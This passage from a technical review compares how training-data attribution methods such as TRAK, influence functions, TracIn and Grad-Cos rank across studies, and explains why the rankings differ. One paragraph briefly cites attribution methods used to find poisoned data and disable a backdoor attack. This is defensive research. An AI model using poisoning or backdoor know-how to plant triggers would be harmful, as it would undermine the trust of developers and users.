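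Architecture also mattered more than size in the limited-access study. For a ResNet-9, TRAK scores from a deeper version of the same network had an LDS of 0.277, while scores from a ResNet-18 with almost the same number of parameters had an LDS of 0.099. Training the proxies to imitate the target model made their outputs more similar to the target's but left the LDS largely unchanged. How well a proxy reproduces the target's outputs therefore does not reliably predict how good its attribution scores will be.

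### The rankings side by side

The table combines these results, but only rows from the same study can be compared, because the studies used different models, data and settings. A dash means the study did not run the test. For *dattri*, each cell gives the grade for logistic regression and then for neural networks. "None" means similar to random, "some" means better than random, and "strong" means much better.

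| Study | Method | Accuracy of local response | Leave-one-out | LDS | Wrong labels | Data selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Exact Hessian | 1st | – | 1st | – | – |
| | Gauss-Newton | 2nd | – | 2nd | – | – |
| | Separate blocks | 3rd | – | 3rd | – | – |
| | EK-FAC | 4th | – | 4th | – | – |
| | K-FAC | 5th | – | 5th | – | – |
| Wang, Nguyen and colleagues | ASTRA | Higher | – | Higher in almost all settings | – | – |
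| | EK-FAC | Lower | – | Lower in almost all settings | – | – |
| *dattri* | Influence function, exact Hessian | – | strong / out of memory | strong / out of memory | strong / out of memory | – |
| | Influence function, conjugate gradient | – | strong / none | strong / some | strong / some | – |
| | Influence function, LiSSA | – | strong / none | strong / some | strong / some | – |
| | Influence function, Arnoldi | – | some / none | some / none | strong / some | – |
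| | TracIn | – | some / none | some / some | strong / some | – |
| | Grad-Dot | – | some / none | some / some | strong / some | – |
| | Grad-Cos | – | some / none | some / some | none / none | – |
| | Representer points | – | some / none | some / none | strong / some | – |
| | TRAK | – | strong / none | strong / strong | strong / strong | – |
| Limited-access study, untrained networks | TRAK | – | – | Best | Best | – |
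| | Influence functions | – | – | Above random | Above random | – |
| | TracIn | – | – | Above random | Above random | – |
| | Representer points | – | – | Near random | Near random | – |
| Limited-access study, GPT-2 | TRAK before fine-tuning | – | – | Slightly higher | – | About equal |
| | TRAK after fine-tuning | – | – | Slightly lower | – | About equal |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | TRAK on smaller proxies | – | – | Little loss down to 1/1,000 of the size | – | Little loss down to about 1/4 of the compute |

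The ranking changes most clearly for Grad-Cos, which has a better LDS than representer points on neural networks but is worse at finding wrong labels. Arnoldi has a worse LDS than Grad-Dot but the same grade for finding wrong labels. The order of the top methods is more stable, and TRAK comes first on neural networks in every test that can separate the methods.

No study in the local response column also appears in the labels or data selection columns, so these studies can't show whether a more accurate solver finds more wrong labels or chooses better data.

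### Why the order changes

A method may do well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different quantities, because the settings suit one test better than the other, or because a test is too noisy to rank the methods. More retraining can reduce the noise and tuning can improve the settings, but neither would remove a difference in what the tests measure.

#### Different targets

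For Grad-Cos, the targets certainly differ. The label test uses self-influence, which for Grad-Cos is the cosine between a gradient and itself. That cosine is always 1, so every example gets the same score, and tuning or retraining can't change this. Grad-Cos can still find bad data when the evaluator uses separate examples as queries.

A difference in targets also probably explains the results for representer points. The method multiplies the derivative of an example's loss by the similarity between its last-layer features and the query's. When an example is its own query, the similarity is the squared length of its features, so a badly fitted example tends to score high. This helps find wrong labels even if the scores don't reflect how the example affects other predictions. Comparing the method with a ranking by training loss would test this explanation, but *dattri* does not include that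 baseline.

Arnoldi's self-influence scores benefit from large gradients in the same way. Its LDS may be poor because it saves computation by working in a small subspace, which can exclude flat directions like those that raised the LDS in Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has tested whether restoring those directions would fix Arnoldi's LDS.

The same flagged examples can also score differently on detection and on retraining, because detection ignores how much each example affected the model. In DATE-LM, removing the conversations LESS chose made the largest model safer than removing those chosen by a better detector. In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, TracIn disabled the attack even though it found only 75% of the poison.

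#### Different tuning

The best evidence that tuning affects how methods rank comes from two studies that both used the LDS on random halves of the data. In *dattri*, TRAK had a higher LDS than influence functions on neural networks. In the study by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, influence functions computed with ASTRA beat TRAK in most settings, even with a single model. A difference between criteria can't explain this reversal.

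The implementations differed considerably. In *dattri*, the conjugate gradient solver stopped after 10 iterations, and LiSSA after 500. TRAK averaged over up to 50 models, but the influence functions did not. The developers tried six damping values for the conjugate gradient version but varied only the projection size for TRAK. Tuning and solver accuracy are the most likely causes of the reversal, but they may not explain all of it, because the models and datasets also differed between the studies.

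Reporting the best result from a search over settings can also make the criteria appear to agree more than they do. A method can score well on both LDS and finding wrong labels even if no single setting does well on both. A fairer comparison would choose the settings on one test and keep them for the others. The limited-access study kept its settings fixed, with a damping of 0.01 for influence functions and only the last checkpoint for TracIn. Separate tuning therefore can't explain why its two tests agreed, but the fixed values may have hurt some methods on both.

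#### Noisy tests

Noise best explains why every method failed the leave-one-out test on the MNIST network. *dattri* supplies only one retrained model for each deleted image, and the network uses dropout, which makes runs vary by randomly switching off units during training. TRAK accurately predicted the effects of removing half the data from the same network, so its scores contained information about retraining. The leave-one-out result can't be used to rank the methods and shouldn't count as evidence that the LDS and leave-one-out effects disagree.

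The LDS results in *dattri* are more dependable. The paper repeated the test with five sets of random subsets and again with five trained models, and the error bars were small except for methods with scores near zero. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain TRAK's lead, though it could affect the order of the weakest methods.

The difference in LDS between the two sets of GPT-2 scores is too small to support a conclusion. The study reports 0.161 for the fine-tuned model in this comparison but 0.169 for what appears to be the same setup in its proxy experiment, a discrepancy more than a third as large as the gap between the two sets of scores. The selection test is also insensitive, because any two selections of 60% of the data must share at least a third of their examples. The results are equally compatible with a real difference in LDS that does not matter for selection and with no real difference.

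None of the three explanations is established for the proxy models. A small proxy might get most scores roughly right, which is enough for a good LDS, but get the highest-ranked examples wrong, and selection depends on those. However, the language-model scores came from only three trained models per size, which adds noise, and the vision experiments used different architectures. Measuring the LDS and the benefit of selection on the same language models, with several proxies of each size, would show whether proxies can be shrunk further for one criterion than for the other.
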